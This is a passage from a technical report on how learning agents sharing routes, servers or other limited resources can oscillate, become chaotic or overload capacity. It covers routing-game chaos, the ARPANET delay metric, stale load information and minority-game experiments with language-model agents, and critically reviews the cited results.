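An operator who checks weekly averages would therefore see traffic split just as the equilibrium predicts. The average costs of the two routes would also be equal, since each cost is proportional to the traffic on that route. In the run above, both routes cost 58.5 on average, the same as at the balance. Users nevertheless pay about 102, because in every round 93% of them are on the crowded route. To detect the problem, the operator has to measure how much the share varies. Relative to the optimum, the average cost is

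1 + (variance of x)/(b(1 − b))

At a = 12 the variance is about 0.184, which gives the extra cost of 74%.

The users are learning badly, as measured by regret, which is the difference between an agent's loss and the loss it would have had by sticking to the best single choice in hindsight. A user who never left route 1 would have had a loss of about 109 in half the rounds and 8 in the other half, or 58.5 on average. The learners' regret is therefore about 43 per round, and a user who ignored all the information and stayed on one route would have a 42% lower loss than they do.

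When costs rise as a power of traffic, the average share may differ from the equilibrium, but the average costs of the two routes still become equal. Operators and users would still struggle to tell from average costs that anything was wrong.

### Why uneven splits can become chaotic

The even split always produces a two-round cycle because the push away from each extreme is equally strong. The logarithm of the odds falls by about a/2 when nearly everyone is on route 1 and rises by about a/2 when nearly everyone is on route 2, so the two changes cancel.

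Suppose instead that the balance has 70% of traffic on route 1. The log odds of choosing route 1 rise by about 0.7a when nearly everyone is on route 2, but fall by only about 0.3a when nearly everyone is on route 1. One jump towards route 1 therefore takes more than one round to undo. Traffic also can't simply alternate between the two extremes, because route 1's average share would then be 50%, and it has to be 70%.

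At a = 20, a system that starts with a share of 0.80 has a lower share, 0.60, three rounds later, while one that starts at 0.85 has a higher share, 0.91. The share after three rounds depends continuously on the starting share, so the system must return exactly to some starting share between 0.80 and 0.85, and that share belongs to a three-round cycle.

Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that if repeated application of a continuous function on an interval has a cycle of length three, it also has cycles of every other length. There is also an uncountable set of starting points that never settle into any cycle, and the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart. Chotibut and colleagues proved that every uneven split has a cycle of three once a is large enough, so all these systems are then chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense.

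They also described the unpredictability in terms of the records an operator might keep, writing one of three letters each round for "near balance", "route 1 overused" or "route 2 overused". If the system were settling, every record would end in an unbroken string of "near balance". In the chaotic regime, the number of possible records grows exponentially with their length.

The theorem establishes that chaotic paths exist, but not that a typical starting point leads to one. At a = 20 and b = 0.7, the system settles into a regular cycle of 0.97, 0.13 and almost 1.00 from nearly every start, which costs users about 78% more than the optimum. Users would have to start at exactly the right share to follow a chaotic path. At other levels of demand, the system does move irregularly from typical starts. When Chotibut and colleagues raised the demand in simulations with b = 0.7, the equilibrium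 gave way to a two-round cycle, then a four-round cycle, and eventually a chaotic regime that attracted the system. They found that the successive doublings follow the same numerical pattern as in the logistic map.

The proof extends to any number of parallel routes, and high enough demand leads to chaos in every case except that of two identical routes. If the steepness of the costs stays the same, however, adding identical routes raises the demand at which the balanced split first becomes unstable, because each route carries less of the traffic.

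### Other learning rules

Palaiopanos and colleagues had proved two years earlier that learners' behaviour could cycle or become chaotic in a congestion game with only two agents. In their simplest case, two agents choose between two identical routes, and the cost of a route is half the number of agents on it. If both agents start with the same probabilities, they follow the routing rule above with b = 0.5. With a learning rate of 1 − e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.99995), a is 10, and each agent's probability of taking route 1 ends up alternating between about 0.14 and 0.86. When the routes had different costs, the agents' behaviour could become chaotic.

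The main result of Palaiopanos and colleagues was a more encouraging one about a second version of the algorithm, which multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost instead of (1 − ε)^cost. Researchers rarely distinguish the two versions because both have the same regret guarantees. But the second version lowers the expected potential in every round until the probabilities stop changing. This holds in all congestion games, with any number of agents, even if each agent has its own learning rate. In the two-agent example, the multiplier for agents that start alike is −1.5 under the first version and almost 0 under the second.

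This guarantee requires 1 − ε × cost to stay positive, so the learning rate must be below one divided by the highest possible cost. In the two-route model, the highest cost is N times the larger of k₁ and k₂, so a larger population has to learn more slowly. With k₁ + k₂ = 1, the condition keeps ε × N below 2. In a large population, learners using the first version would also be far below its threshold of 8 if they kept to the same limit. Much of the protection therefore comes from the cap on the learning rate, and agents would need to know the highest possible cost to stay below that cap.

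The instability also occurs with learning rules other than multiplicative weights. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) extended the results to a broad family of rules in which an agent picks the probabilities that minimise its total past cost, weighted by the learning rate, plus a penalty that discourages extreme choices. One such penalty gives multiplicative weights. For all the penalties they considered, any fixed learning rate leads to chaos at high enough demand unless the equilibrium split is even, and the average share still equals the equilibrium share.

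The threshold depends on the choice of penalty. With the penalty −log x − log(1 − x), for example, an even split becomes unstable at a = 16 instead of 8.

Bielawski and colleagues also found a case that the multiplier test would miss. With one penalty and a balance of 0.61, the equilibrium was stable, so small deviations died out. But when the system started further from equilibrium, it went into a two-round cycle or, at other settings, into chaos, and stayed there. A designer who saw this system recover from a small disturbance might declare it safe, although a larger shock, such as a road closure, could start an oscillation that continued after the road reopened.

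Other researchers have studied games beyond route choice. According to Chotibut and colleagues, Galla and Farmer found chaos across a wide range of settings in two-player games with many options, and Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that it remained common with more players. Such games usually have no potential function, so there was less reason to expect stability. Congestion games do have one, which makes it more surprising that they can still become chaotic when everyone learns at once.

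### Do learning rates shrink in time?

All the results so far assume a fixed learning rate, but according to the theory behind these algorithms, the rate should fall over time. A standard choice is 1/√n in round n. With constant demand, this eventually brings a below the threshold, and users can settle at the balance.

The time this takes grows with the square of demand. With an even split and a demand of 10,000 units, a drops below 8 after about 1.6 million rounds. That is more than 4,000 years for commuters who choose once a day, or 18 days for programs that choose once a second. Chotibut and colleagues add that demand may grow in the meantime. If it grows in proportion to √n, it cancels the fall in the learning rate, and the system can remain chaotic forever.

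Users also may not be willing to lower their rates this far. A program with a tiny learning rate hardly reacts when a road closes or a server fails, so its owner has a reason to keep the rate higher. Bielawski and colleagues cite experiments and statistical studies in which people appear to learn much faster than the guarantees on regret allow.

A more flexible approach is to let agents adjust their learning rates as they go. This can work well in small games. For instance, agents that learn faster when they are losing and more slowly when they are winning reach equilibrium in all games with two players and two actions. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) tests a similar idea in the two-route model. The agents compare the average costs of the two routes so far, giving more weight to rounds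 in which they learned faster. They learn slowly when one route is clearly better, to avoid overcorrecting, and faster when the routes look about equal, to explore.

This rule fails because the average costs are misleading. They become equal even while traffic swings from one route to the other, so the agents estimate little difference between the routes. The rule sets its highest learning rate for that situation, and the agents' rates converge to it. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved that the system is Li-Yorke chaotic for any uneven split if the agents' minimum learning rate is high enough for the demand. Their result counts against adaptive rates with a high minimum, but it does not cover rates that shrink to zero. The case against shrinking rates rests on the long waiting times.

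### Users who do not update in step

A stronger objection is that the model has all users revise their choices at the same moment, which real users do not do. The potential function guarantees that users would settle if they moved one at a time, and real behaviour is probably somewhere between these two cases.

The multiplier shows how much this helps. Suppose that in each round a random fraction p of users update their probabilities and the rest keep theirs. Near the balance, the population then moves only p times as far, and the multiplier becomes 1 − p × ab(1 − b). With an even split and a learning rate of 0.05, the demand at which the balance becomes unstable is:

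| Fraction of users who update each round | Threshold demand |
|---|---|
| All | 156 |
| Half | 312 |
| One in ten | 1,560 |
| One in a hundred | about 15,600 |

Spreading out updates therefore lets the system handle much more demand, but there is still a limit if the fraction of users who update each round stays the same as demand grows. The calculation also assumes that users who skip a round ignore its costs. If they later catch up on everything they missed, they react more strongly and to older information, and delay alone can cause oscillation.

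How closely users' updates coincide depends on what prompts them. Commuters all choose once each morning. Drivers who listen to the same traffic report hear about a jam together, and if a company sends a new routing model to its whole fleet overnight, all its vehicles change at the same time. Independent programs that update after each of their own jobs come much closer to updating one at a time. The 100 agents in Schaerf, Shoham and Tennenholtz's load-balancing experiment also saw only the delays on computers they had used, so they could not all discover an idle computer in the same round.

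Differences in learning rates help less than differences in timing. Chotibut and colleagues simulated two equal groups that learned at different rates but both updated every round. In one case, a was 10 for one group and 30 for the other, the balance was 0.7, and the shares did not settle. Near the balance, the population behaves as if everyone had the average value of a, which here is 20, about twice the threshold. Slow learners can stabilise a mixed population only if they bring the average below the threshold.

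Users who do not learn can help stabilise the split. Suppose 30% of the traffic consists of vehicles whose routing software learns, and the other drivers split evenly between two identical roads out of habit. At a learning rate of 0.05, the threshold for instability rises from 156 to about 520 units of demand, because only 30% of the traffic responds to an imbalance. The habitual drivers also limit the damage. Even if all the learning vehicles switched roads together every day, each road's share would vary only between 35% and 65%, and the average cost would be 9% above the optimum. If more drivers then bought learning vehicles, the threshold would fall and the possible swings would grow, even with the same roads and total traffic.

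### From equations to working systems

The proofs assume that the share of traffic on each road exactly matches the users' probabilities. In a real system, a finite number of users choose at random, so the share varies by chance. If 234 users each tossed a coin to choose a road, the share on one road would typically differ from a half by about three percentage points. That variation is small compared with a swing from 7% to 93%, so it would hardly hide such an overshoot. Randomness matters more for chaos, which mathematicians define rigorously only for systems without randomness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists as an open question whether the chaos found in idealised learning algorithms also occurs in the noisy versions that people use.

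In simulations closer to practice, cited by Chotibut and colleagues, Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan (2018) modelled mobile devices choosing between wireless networks. With 20 devices and three networks, neither multiplicative weights nor EXP3, a variant that learns only from the option it has chosen, reached equilibrium, and both did worse than simple greedy rules. This supports the view that good guarantees on regret do not ensure good performance in a shared network. It is weaker evidence of overshoot, because in a later paper the same researchers blamed EXP3's poor results mainly on how slowly it stabilises. A designer who raised the learning rate to address that slowness would also bring the system closer to the threshold at which it overshoots.

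## How delayed information produces oscillation

In the routing model above, users knew the costs of each round before they chose again. On real networks the information is usually older, because delays have to be measured and reported before anyone can react to them. If the reports are old enough, a scheme can oscillate even when its users follow a fixed rule and learn nothing. This happened on the ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the Internet.

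### Alternating links on the ARPANET

From May 1979, the ARPANET's switching nodes chose routes by measured delay. Each node averaged the delay on each of its outgoing links over ten seconds and sent the result to all other nodes if it had changed enough. Every node then used the paths with the lowest total delay. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) reports that this worked well in light traffic, when a link's delay depended mainly on its length and speed. In heavy traffic, the delay also depended on queues, which in turn depended on the routes the nodes had just chosen.

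Khanna and Zinky give the example of two regions joined by two identical links, A and B. If most traffic is on A, the reported delay on A is long and all the nodes switch to B. The next reports show B congested and A free, so the traffic moves back. This continues until traffic subsides, and in the meantime about half the capacity between the regions is unused.

The swings were large because a congested link could report a cost 20 times that of an idle link of the same speed, and nothing limited how far the cost could change between reports. All nodes also recalculated their routes as soon as a report arrived. Khanna and Zinky used the ARPANET's layout and peak traffic from July 1987 to calculate that an average link would lose over 90% of its traffic if it reported a cost equal to that of four ordinary links. Under the delay formula, a link reported that cost once it was 75% full.

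In July 1987 engineers changed only the cost formula in the routing method. The new formula averaged recent measurements with earlier ones. For a typical link, it kept the cost constant up to 50% utilisation and capped it at three times the idle cost. The cost could change by only a little more than half the idle cost from one report to the next. A link that was 75% full now had the same cost as two ordinary links and lost less than 30% of its traffic to other routes.

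Between May and August 1987 the average round-trip delay fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, even though traffic rose by 13%. The new formula was not the only cause, because the shortest available paths for the traffic were also 18% shorter in August. Khanna and Zinky attribute most of the improvement to steadier routing and better load sharing. Link costs could still oscillate, but within limits that kept some traffic on every link.

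The engineers could not easily have made the nodes update at different times. Packets carried only their destination, so nodes with different information might have forwarded them in loops.

### The critical delay

In 1988 Huberman and Hogg proposed a model that shows how old information has to be before a balance becomes unstable. Youssefmir and Huberman (1995), in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, restate it for a large population that shares two resources. Let f be the fraction of agents using the first resource. Agents reconsider their choice at random times, at an average rate α, using information that is τ old. An agent that reconsiders picks the first resource with probability ρ, which depends on the old value of f:

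df/dt = −α × [f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))]

At the balance, f equals ρ. Near it, suppose that each extra percentage point of agents on the first resource lowers the probability of choosing it by k percentage points. The number k measures how strongly agents respond. A small deviation d from the balance then changes at the rate

−α × d(t) − αk × d(t − τ)

The first term always pulls the system back towards the balance point. The second pulls it back only while the old deviation has the same sign as the current one. If the system has since crossed the balance point, agents are still correcting the old imbalance and push the system further away.

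If k is below 1, the first term is strong enough to make deviations die out at any delay. If k is above 1, there is a critical delay at which the system can oscillate with constant amplitude. To find it, set d = cos(ωt), where ω is the speed of the oscillation. This solves the equation only if cos(ωτ) = −1/k and ω = αk × sin(ωτ), which together give

τ = arccos(−1/k) / (α√(k² − 1))

with the angle in radians. For k = 2 and α = 1, the critical delay is 2.094/1.732, or about 1.21. If agents reconsider once a minute on average, the balance is therefore unstable when their information is more than about 73 seconds old. At that point, one full oscillation takes three times the delay, or about 3.6 minutes.

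| Response strength k | Critical delay, in average intervals between an agent's choices |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | None |
| 1.1 | 5.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.36 |

Agents in this model can produce oscillation by reacting to the same old state, even though they reconsider independently and not all at the same instant. Agents that reconsider twice as often can tolerate only half the delay.

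### What learning adds

If users respond in a fixed way, a designer can measure k and the delay and check which side of the boundary the system is on. Learning can later move the system across that boundary.

In the model, agents perceive each resource's payoff with a random error of standard deviation σ. When σ is smaller, more agents pick the resource that looked better in the old information, so k is larger. With the payoffs in Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations and σ = 0.5, k is about 1.6 and the critical delay is about 1.8 time units. Halving σ raises k to about 3.4 and reduces the critical delay to 0.57, which would destabilise a system whose information is one time unit old.

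The model treats σ as fixed, but learning agents could plausibly reduce it by averaging more observations. They could also sharpen their response by exploring less as they become more confident. Either change would help a single agent in a steady system, but if the whole population makes the same change, the system may start to oscillate even though the delay and the resources are unchanged.

Learners that adjust their previous probabilities, instead of choosing afresh, are also more sensitive to delay. The two-route model from the last section shows this. Near an even split, each round changes a learner's deviation by −a/4 times the deviation in the reported round, where a combines demand and learning rate. Users with the fixed policy described there set their new deviation to −a/4 times the reported one, whatever they did before. At a learning rate of 0.05 for the learners, and the same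 strength of response for the fixed users, the balance becomes unstable at these levels of demand:

| Extra rounds of delay | Learners | Fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 78 |
| 1 | 78 | 78 |
| 2 | 48 | 78 |
| 5 | 22 | 78 |
| 10 | 12 | 78 |

Delay slows the fixed users' oscillation but does not change their threshold. Learners are steadier than fixed users when information is fresh. When it is old, they keep adding corrections in the same direction every round until the reports show that traffic has passed the balance, which happened several rounds earlier. A designer who tests learners with instant feedback could therefore conclude that they are safer than fixed users, and find the opposite once reports arrive late.

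### Quiet periods that end in bursts

Learning can also stabilise a system with old information. Youssefmir and Huberman studied agents that choose among strategies that each use information of a particular age. Agents occasionally reconsider their strategy and are more likely to pick one whose users together earn a larger share of the total payoff. Hogg and Huberman had proposed this mechanism in 1991 to control chaos in distributed computing.

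One example had 100 strategies, with delays from 5 to 45 time units, and 99% of agents began with a delay of 5. Resource use was chaotic at first, then settled as agents spread across the strategies. Agents with information of different ages react to different parts of an oscillation, so their reactions partly cancel.

That result came from equations for a very large population, which leave out chance variation. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents, the system also became calm, but bursts of oscillation kept interrupting it. Bursts also occurred when all agents had equally old information and their strategies were preferences for one resource or the other.

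A simpler simulation, with 2,000 agents and delays of 0, 3 and 5, shows the cause. The share of agents using each strategy determines whether the balance is stable. With these payoffs, it is stable if more than about 35% use current information, however old the others' information is. But once the system is calm, old and current information are the same, so all strategies earn the same on average. Agents then have no reason to prefer current information, and their random switching makes the mix of strategies drift. Enough drift makes the balance unstable, and a burst begins. Strategies that perform well during the burst regain users, which calms the system until the mix drifts too far again.

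When agents reconsidered their strategies more often, bursts were more frequent but shorter. A larger population helps less than one might expect, because small random changes in the mix of strategies can add up.

Youssefmir and Huberman derived which mixes are stable and why nothing corrects the drift during calm periods. Their evidence for the bursts comes from simulation, and they give no formula for how often bursts occur. An operator who monitors only resource use would have little warning of a burst, because use can look steady while the mix approaches the stability boundary.

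### Herding on old load reports

Publishing servers' queue lengths can cause a similar problem when users follow fixed rules. In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher (2000) simulated 100 servers that each finish one job per time unit on average, with jobs arriving at 90% of total capacity. Sending each job to the shortest queue works very well if queue lengths are current. If they come from a shared board that is updated only periodically, all the jobs that arrive between two updates go to the few servers that had the shortest queues at the last update.

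Suppose the board shows ten idle servers and the next update is ten time units away. About 900 jobs arrive in that time, so each of the ten servers receives about 90 jobs but can finish only about ten. The other 90 servers work through their queues and may become idle. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour. At high load, the shortest-queue rule did worse than choosing a server at random, even when the intervals between updates were short. Random choice uses no information and gives an average time of 10 units per job there.

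Picking two servers at random and using the one with the shorter reported queue worked much better. When the reported queue lengths were exactly 1, 5 or 10 time units old, jobs' average times were 3.2, 4.9 and 6.7 respectively. Comparing three servers was worse than comparing two over a wide range of delays, because the extra comparison sent more jobs to the same servers. When the information was very old, choosing a server at random was best.

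The shortest-queue rule also did much better when each job had information of a different, random age, even though the average age was the same. Jobs that arrived together then tended to join different queues because their information differed, and some had nearly current information.

Engineers had the same problem with TranSend, a working system whose queue lengths oscillated rapidly because it updated load information periodically. They solved it essentially by adding each new job to the recorded queue length as it was sent, without waiting for the next update. This requires a central record of all the jobs sent. *Interpreting Stale Load Information* (1999) instead proposes rules that account for the age of load information. It also notes that sending requests to the machine that appeared least loaded was still common in practice.

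### How gently users have to move

Old information need not cause oscillation if users respond to it gently enough. In *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, Fischer and Vöcking (2005) studied networks in which many small agents reconsider their paths at random times, using a board of link delays updated at fixed intervals. If agents always switch to a path that looks better, they can oscillate no matter how often the board is updated.

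Suppose there are two identical links, and each agent reconsiders once per time unit on average. Everyone who reconsiders before the next update moves to the link that looked better on the board. If the time between updates, T, is 1, the traffic settles into a cycle with 73% on one link at one update and 73% on the other at the next. More frequent updates shrink these swings but don't remove them. With T = 0.1, each link still peaks at 52.5%.

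Fischer and Vöcking's solution is for agents to switch with a probability that depends on how much delay they would save. On the two links, let this probability be s times the saving, and let β be the amount by which a link's delay would rise if its share of traffic went from 0 to 1. If the first link has a share d above one half, its delay exceeds the other's by 2βd. About half the agents are on it, so a share of about ½ × T × s × 2βd = sβTd leaves before the next update. The multiplier near the balance is therefore

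m = 1 − sβT

Small deviations die out if sβT is below 2, and they do so without overshooting if it is below 1.

*Dynamic Selfish Routing* (Fischer, 2007) gives the general condition for convergence. Agents must switch at a rate inversely proportional to both the update period and the steepest slope of any link's delay, so if the board is updated half as often, they must switch half as readily. A large class of switching rules that meet this condition converges to equilibrium for any finite update period, provided that the slopes are bounded.

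The drawback is that imbalances take longer to correct. With sβT = 0.5, an imbalance halves at each update, so reducing it from 16 percentage points to 1 takes four updates. That is four minutes if the board updates every minute and four hours if it updates hourly. Agents must also allow for the steepest slope anywhere in the network, which slows correction elsewhere. Where delay rises only a tenth as steeply, the multiplier is 0.95, and halving an imbalance takes about 14 updates.

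Queues are a difficult case because their delay rises more steeply as load approaches capacity. On the slower server in the report's first example, response time increases at a rate of about 6 seconds per additional job per second when the server is idle, and 100 seconds at the equilibrium. This rate has no upper limit as the server approaches capacity, so the guarantee applies only if something else keeps the load below a known level.

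Convergence can still be fast enough for practical use. Fischer found a way of sampling paths for which the bound on the time to reach an approximate equilibrium grows only with the logarithm of the steepest slope, whereas earlier bounds in similar models grew in proportion to it. In his simulations with realistic web traffic, a routing protocol based on these ideas converged quickly and substantially increased the traffic the network carried. *Distributed Adaptive Routing in Communication Networks* (Jonglez and Gaujal, 2016) describes another routing algorithm that tolerates outdated information and converges arbitrarily close to an equilibrium using only local information.

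These guarantees depend on users following the prescribed rule. A user too small to affect a link's delay may do better by switching at once, and a learning agent could discover this. Mitzenmacher tested a similar temptation by letting some jobs go to the shortest reported queue while the rest used the two-server rule:

| Age of information | Share of jobs using the shortest queue | Their average time | Other jobs' average time |
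|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.20 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.03 | 3.26 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.67 | 4.96 |
| 5 | 25% | 7.16 | 5.71 |
| 10 | 1% | 6.89 | 6.81 |
| 10 | 25% | 10.94 | 8.24 |

The jobs in this simulation did not learn, but the figures show what a learner would find if it compared average times. With information 5 time units old, using the shortest queue is no longer an advantage once about 5% of jobs do it. Learners might therefore stop switching to the shortest queue at that point, when the average time for all jobs is only about 2% higher than if every job had followed the two-server rule. With fresher information, using the shortest queue is still an advantage when a quarter of jobs do it, so the practice could spread further.

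Average time may also be the wrong measure for some users. When information was 10 time units old and 5% of jobs used the shortest queue, those jobs took longer on average than the others, but their times varied less. An agent trained to meet deadlines could therefore learn to keep using the shortest queue, even though doing so raises everyone's average time.

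## Why similar agents overload a limited resource

In the examples so far, users overshoot because they react too strongly or react to old information. Agents with fresh information can still overload a resource if too many of them make the same decision at once.

### The El Farol problem and the minority game

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the standard version of this problem in 1994. Each week a group of people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) restates the rules: the bar is enjoyable if attendance stays below a limit and unpleasant otherwise, people can't consult one another, and they know only past attendance. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

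In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced this to the minority game, in which an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two options and those in the smaller group win. It resembles the choice between two equal servers, except that an agent's reward depends only on which side is less crowded, not on how large the difference is.

### Independent and correlated requests

Suppose seven devices share a wireless channel that can carry two transmissions at a time. If each device transmits independently with probability 2/7, average demand equals capacity. But more than two devices transmit in 32% of rounds, which overloads the channel, and fewer than two transmit in 36%, which leaves capacity unused. To reduce overload to about 5% of rounds, each device would have to transmit with a probability of 13%, which would leave more than half the capacity unused on average.

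For N agents that each make a request with probability q, Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of total demand as

variance = Nq(1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. It is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always decide alike. The factor N − 1 appears because each agent forms a pair with every other agent, so a correlation too weak to notice in any one pair can account for most of the total.

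The 10,000 electric heaters from the first section show how strong this effect is. Each runs one-tenth of the time, and the supplier has capacity for 1,100. If total demand is roughly bell-shaped, the formula gives:

| Correlation between two heaters | Standard deviation of demand | Chance of overload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | less than 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 99 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 301 | 37% |

Mori and Johnson conclude that correlation makes overload more likely. This is true of the heaters, where capacity is well above average demand, but not always of small groups without that margin. If the seven devices always decided alike, all of them would transmit in 29% of rounds and the channel would be idle in the rest. Overload would be slightly less frequent than with independent devices, but average excess demand would be three times as high.

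### How a shared history makes agents alike

Agents can become correlated without communicating, by learning from the same record. In the minority game, each agent has a few strategies, which *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs* describes as look-up tables that predict the next winning option from the winners of the last m rounds. An agent scores each of its tables by how often it would have been right, and uses the one with the highest score.

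With m = 1 there are four possible tables: always choose A, always choose B, repeat the last winner, or switch away from it. Suppose each agent receives two at random. All agents see the same winners, so they rank the four tables in the same order. The 7/16 of agents that hold at least one copy of the top table use it. The exact opposite of that table is right only when the top one is wrong, so it ranks last, and only the 1/16 of agents that drew it twice use it. Another 5/16 of agents use the second table, and 3/16 use the third. One of these two middle tables always agrees with the top table, so the option the top table recommends attracts either 62.5% or 75% of all agents, who lose because they are in the majority. If 101 agents tossed coins instead, more than 61 would rarely choose the same option.

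Longer histories allow more tables, so fewer agents share one. Agents use the two options most evenly when 2ᵐ/N is about 0.35, which means m = 5 for 101 agents. At that ratio, about half of all agents stick permanently to one of their two tables, according to *No-boarding buses* (2019). With far more possible tables, agents have little in common, and *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* reports that the result approaches that of random choice.

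### Seven small language models

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested a similar game with language models small enough to run on a device. Seven agents used six models of 124 to 410 million parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. They competed for a resource with a capacity C between 1 and 6.

Each round, a model received the recent demand figures as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigned a probability to each possible next digit. A separate program, which knew the capacity, added up the probabilities of all values that would fit. Let f be this sum, and let d be the agent's disposition, a number between 0 and 1. The agent then made a request with probability

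d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f)

If f is 0.8, an agent with d = 1 follows the forecast and makes a request 80% of the time, while an agent with d = 0 does the opposite and makes one 20% of the time. At d = 0.5, the forecast has no effect. If demand fitted within capacity, agents that had made a request scored +1 and the others scored −1. If demand exceeded capacity, the scores were reversed.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

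| Level | Agents | Does d change? | Overload when capacity is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent draws with probability C/N | No | Lowest |
| 2 | Identical models | Yes | Highest |
| 3 | Different models | No | In between |
| 4 | Different models | Yes | High |
| 5 | Different models that form groups | Yes | Lower than at level 4 |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and simulated the others with 20 random seeds of 500 rounds each. He calls the changes in d reinforcement learning, but the models' weights never change, so the language model is a frozen policy and only the single number d adapts. At level 4, an agent only shifts its disposition by small random amounts.

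At level 5, agents joined groups with similar dispositions, usually two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. If the members of each group act together and the groups act independently, the variance of demand is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven agents act together and 7 if they all act independently. With 15 agents and scarce capacity (C/N = 0.40), groups limited herding and so reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points. At C/N = 0.67, they increased overload by 8.9 points. Johnson programmed the grouping rule, so the experiment does not show that agents would form such groups on their own.

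The ranking of the levels reversed at a C/N of about 0.5, including in runs with 11 and 15 agents. Above 0.6, where capacity was ample, overload at levels 4 and 5 was close to zero. Johnson concludes that diversity and learning are harmful when a resource is scarce but helpful when it is plentiful. He suggests that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical, cheap software, while seven cars sharing five stations should use diverse models that learn.

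At level 5 with C = 1, the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2% of the time. An agent that follows its forecast wins an overloaded round by correctly predicting the overload and holding back, so it receives nothing from the resource. Since only 8.5% of rounds were not overloaded, at least 75.7 of those 84.2 percentage points must come from holding back.

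### How much of this is due to learning?

Much of the reversal at 0.5 has a simpler explanation. The agents' initial dispositions were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they averaged 0.5. If all the models make the same forecast, the average probability of a request is therefore exactly one half, whatever the forecast. Johnson reports that level 5 demand stayed at around three or four requests even when capacity was higher.

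Seven agents that simply toss coins would also average 3.5 requests. The table compares their overload with that of agents that know the capacity and the size of the group:

| Capacity | Overload if each requests with probability C/7 | Overload if each tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coin tossers do worse at capacities up to 3 and better at 4 or more, so the reversal again comes at a C/N of about 0.5. They also come close to Johnson's 91.5% at a capacity of 1, and to zero when capacity is ample. Coins have no models, learning or groups, so a reversal at this point is not by itself evidence that any of these matters. The differences between levels 4 and 5 are better evidence, because those experiments used the same models and random seeds.

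The comparison also favours level 1 because its agents receive the correct probability in advance. Cheap software on the seven cars would match this result only if it were given the number of cars and stations and each car drew its random numbers independently. Level 2, which uses identical models with changing dispositions, did worst.

The low overload at high capacity is an advantage where overload is dangerous, but it came partly from leaving capacity unused. Level 1 agents could get the same benefit by making fewer requests. At a capacity of 5, lowering their request probability from 5/7 to 1/2 would cut overload from 36% to 6%.

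### Do larger models do worse?

Mori and Johnson had tested much larger models a month earlier, in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds with three or four agents. The prompts gave the capacity, the number of players and the attendance for the last five to ten rounds, and told each agent to maximise its score under the same scoring rule. Most agents also had a short personality description, such as "optimist" or "risk-averse". Their weights were frozen, so they could adapt only through the changing history in their prompts.

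With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. If each agent had independently made a request with probability 0.5, the capacity divided by the number of agents, they would have overloaded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson attribute the larger models' result to similar reasoning, which makes their requests coincide.

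The overload figures alone do not show this, because the larger models may simply have been more inclined to make requests. Four independent agents would reach 53.8% if each made a request 64% of the time, and 72.5% if each did so 74% of the time.

In the runs where three large models had the same personality, the overload is more likely to have come from how often each agent made requests than from synchronised choices. Overload ranged from 25% for risk-averse agents to 89% for optimists, but the correlations between agents' choices were weak. Mori and Johnson note that optimists made requests about 90% of the time. Independent agents that did so would overload the system in 97% of rounds, so synchronisation isn't needed to explain the optimists' 89%.

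The random baseline also doesn't account for the agents' incentives. If three agents each make a request with probability one half, the fourth wins half the time if it makes a request, but only one time in eight if it doesn't. An agent trying to maximise its score will therefore make more requests than in the baseline. In the only Nash equilibrium where all four agents use the same probability, that probability is about 65%, and the system is overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this. Their overload may therefore be due more to the scoring rule than to how well they reason.

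Other designs encourage overload even more. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), agents earn 10 for attending an uncrowded bar, lose 2 for attending a crowded one and earn 1 for staying home. With these payoffs, an agent should go unless it thinks the chance of a crowd is above 75%, so even rational agents would keep going to a bar that was crowded most of the time.

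Mori and Johnson report no confidence intervals for their comparison of model sizes, and they acknowledge that it is not fully controlled, because personalities and exploration methods may have differed between the two sets of runs. Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds are overloaded, the average agent must contribute to overload in at least 54% of rounds. But they place 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models in a category whose members contributed in only 21% of rounds on average.

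Newer studies have tested related games instead of repeating this comparison. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) covers about 53,000 games and finds that copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they need to differ. But several of the locally run models scored very badly in such games, far below the models hosted by large providers. This counts against a general rule that more capable models coordinate worse.

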